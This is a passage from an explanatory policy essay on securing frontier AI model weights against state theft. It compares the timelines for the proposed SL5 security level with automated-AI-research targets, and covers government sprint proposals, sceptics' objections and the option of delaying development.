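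Later sources don't provide a clear update. In its July 2026 study of algorithmic insights, RAND wrote that most frontier developers "might already be implementing" the measures at its lower levels, but those levels concern know-how, not weights. RAND's SL3 plan suggests that not every laboratory has reached SL3, but it doesn't show how many have. Even an accurate estimate from 2025 could be out of date, and only outside testing would establish a laboratory's actual level.

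Nobody seems to claim that a laboratory has reached SL5. Nevo wrote in his essay that if American security suddenly depended on protecting AI systems from hostile states, the country would be "years away" from being able to do so.

### Whether it would be in time

Thiergart and colleagues say a primary use for SL5 is in an AI laboratory that is close to fully automating its research. At that point, they argue, much of a model's value comes from using it inside the company. A model that served the public could not stay on the isolated network, and Thiergart asked in her talk whether inference could continue at SL5 at all.

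OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The table compares that date with three readings of the task force's target, assuming a laboratory decides to activate SL5 as soon as the option exists. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* gives three to six months for activation, while the newer draft gives up to six months.

| Option ready | SL5 active after three months | SL5 active after six months | Delay after March 2028 |
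|---|---|---|---|
| January 2028 | April 2028 | July 2028 | 1–4 months |
| December 2028 | March 2029 | June 2029 | 12–15 months |
| December 2029 | March 2030 | June 2030 | 24–27 months |

SL5 would arrive late in every row of the table. A laboratory would need everything ready by September 2027 to have SL5 active by March 2028, after a six-month changeover. The task force acknowledges on its page that, on the default path, SL5 will probably come after AI starts to automate AI research. In her talk, Thiergart said the effort was probably about three years late.

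Both sides of the comparison are uncertain. OpenAI's date is a target, and the company could miss it or announce a system that still depends heavily on people. Building projects and new chips also run late. But Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that the current generation of AI might be one to two years from building the next by itself. If he is right, that will happen between early 2027 and early 2028, before the earliest date in the table.

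The most important threshold for misuse is whether a stolen model can help someone do serious harm, not whether it can automate research. In computer security, models have arguably crossed that threshold already. In February 2026, as a precaution, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model at the High level for cybersecurity. On 1 September, 16 months before the earliest date for the SL5 option, it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at Critical, the highest level.

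RAND's timetable for SL3 is at least as long as the seven months between those announcements. A company that started on SL3 when a model reached High might still be working on it when the next model reached Critical. Companies therefore have to base their security on forecasts of what models will be able to do, because a company that waits for test results will often be late.

The biological thresholds are less alarming. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that Mythos 5 had not crossed its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, although it wrote that the model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Developers had accepted the lower threshold, for help with known weapons, in 2025. A main worry at that threshold is misuse by people with little expertise, and SL3 would stop many of the thieves likely to give them the model. A laboratory can therefore put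 useful protection against such misuse in place long before SL5 exists.

### A government-backed sprint

Nevo proposes that the American government spend two to three years making SL5 possible. The White House would coordinate the work. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, would fund ways to harden software, and other agencies would help with chips and staff checks. Every three months, intelligence and military teams would attack important AI systems with methods that private testers can't use, such as the government's own zero-days.

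The Defense or Energy Department would start with small facilities that run finished models, much like RAND's later design. The department could use them to test equipment, train staff and house models found after training to be dangerous. Full-scale centres would follow, which the government would own and public-private partnerships would run. This would give officials more control over the most capable models, so the earlier concern about misuse by a model's owner would apply to the government too.

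Nevo argues that developing these tools does not slow AI down, because nobody has to use them until the need is clear. That makes the plan easier to support, but it postpones the hardest choice, which is when to switch to them. A laboratory will be most tempted to delay the switch when its model is most valuable and its rivals are close behind. If officials want the tools to be used, they should agree in advance on what would trigger the switch.

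The government has done much less so far. In July 2026 NIST published a draft, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), which compares AI data centres with older supercomputers and makes basic recommendations. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* notes that the guidance is voluntary for companies, but earlier NIST documents became conditions of government contracts. The programme for a NIST (2026) workshop that month listed talks on the SL5 draft and RAND's SL3 standard. Both documents build on NIST's catalogue, which should make it easier for the agency to adopt parts of them.

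### The case that it can't be done

Some people with experience of high-security work think no company can protect a file it is using from a determined state for two years. Any working system needs people, suppliers and connections, and a leading intelligence service can try to exploit all of them. These sceptics also predict that companies would refuse real isolation, adopt a weaker substitute and call it equivalent.

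Some evidence supports them. IAPS notes that foreign attackers often breach even high-security government systems. The SL5 draft leaves several of its hardest problems open, including staff checks, hostile data and connections between distant sites. The prediction about substitutes is also plausible, because a company that certifies its own buildings has an obvious reason to be lenient.

However, the sceptics' argument is strongest against a claim that SL5 guarantees protection. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state has a 90% chance of stealing a model within two years under present security and a 50% chance under an imperfect SL5. The laboratory would still be more likely to keep the model secure while it was most dangerous. Thiergart makes a similar case for containing advanced AI. She thinks no system could contain a superintelligent model indefinitely, but strong security could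 gain time and make attacks much more expensive. Whether SL5 is worth tens of billions of dollars depends on how much it reduces the risk, which no one has measured.

### Waiting for security

A developer could also slow down until its security catches up. Based on the dates in the table, OpenAI would have to delay its automated researcher by one to 27 months. Anthropic's policy followed this principle until the 2026 rewrite.

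Delaying training protects better against theft than delaying release, because once a model exists, a thief can copy it whether or not customers can use it. Delaying release still helps, because the developer can limit outgoing data more tightly while customers aren't using the model.

As with security spending, a delay by one company has limited value if others continue. If open-weight models still trail by about four months, they could match the model being protected before a 15-month delay ended. Developers would gain more from a joint delay if they could verify that everyone was observing it.

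In August 2026, Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, considered a call by AI company employees for governments to "pace" frontier development. They were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the risks of badly designed rules. If pacing became necessary, they would first define when automated research was likely to pose severe dangers, then encourage companies past that point to move resources from the riskiest research to making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. Their proposal covers automated research in general and does not require SL5. But governments could take the same approach to security by requiring SL3 or SL5 before a company trained a model above a set level of ability. They would have to announce the rule years ahead, because a company told in 2028 that it needed a shielded data centre could not have one ready that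 year.
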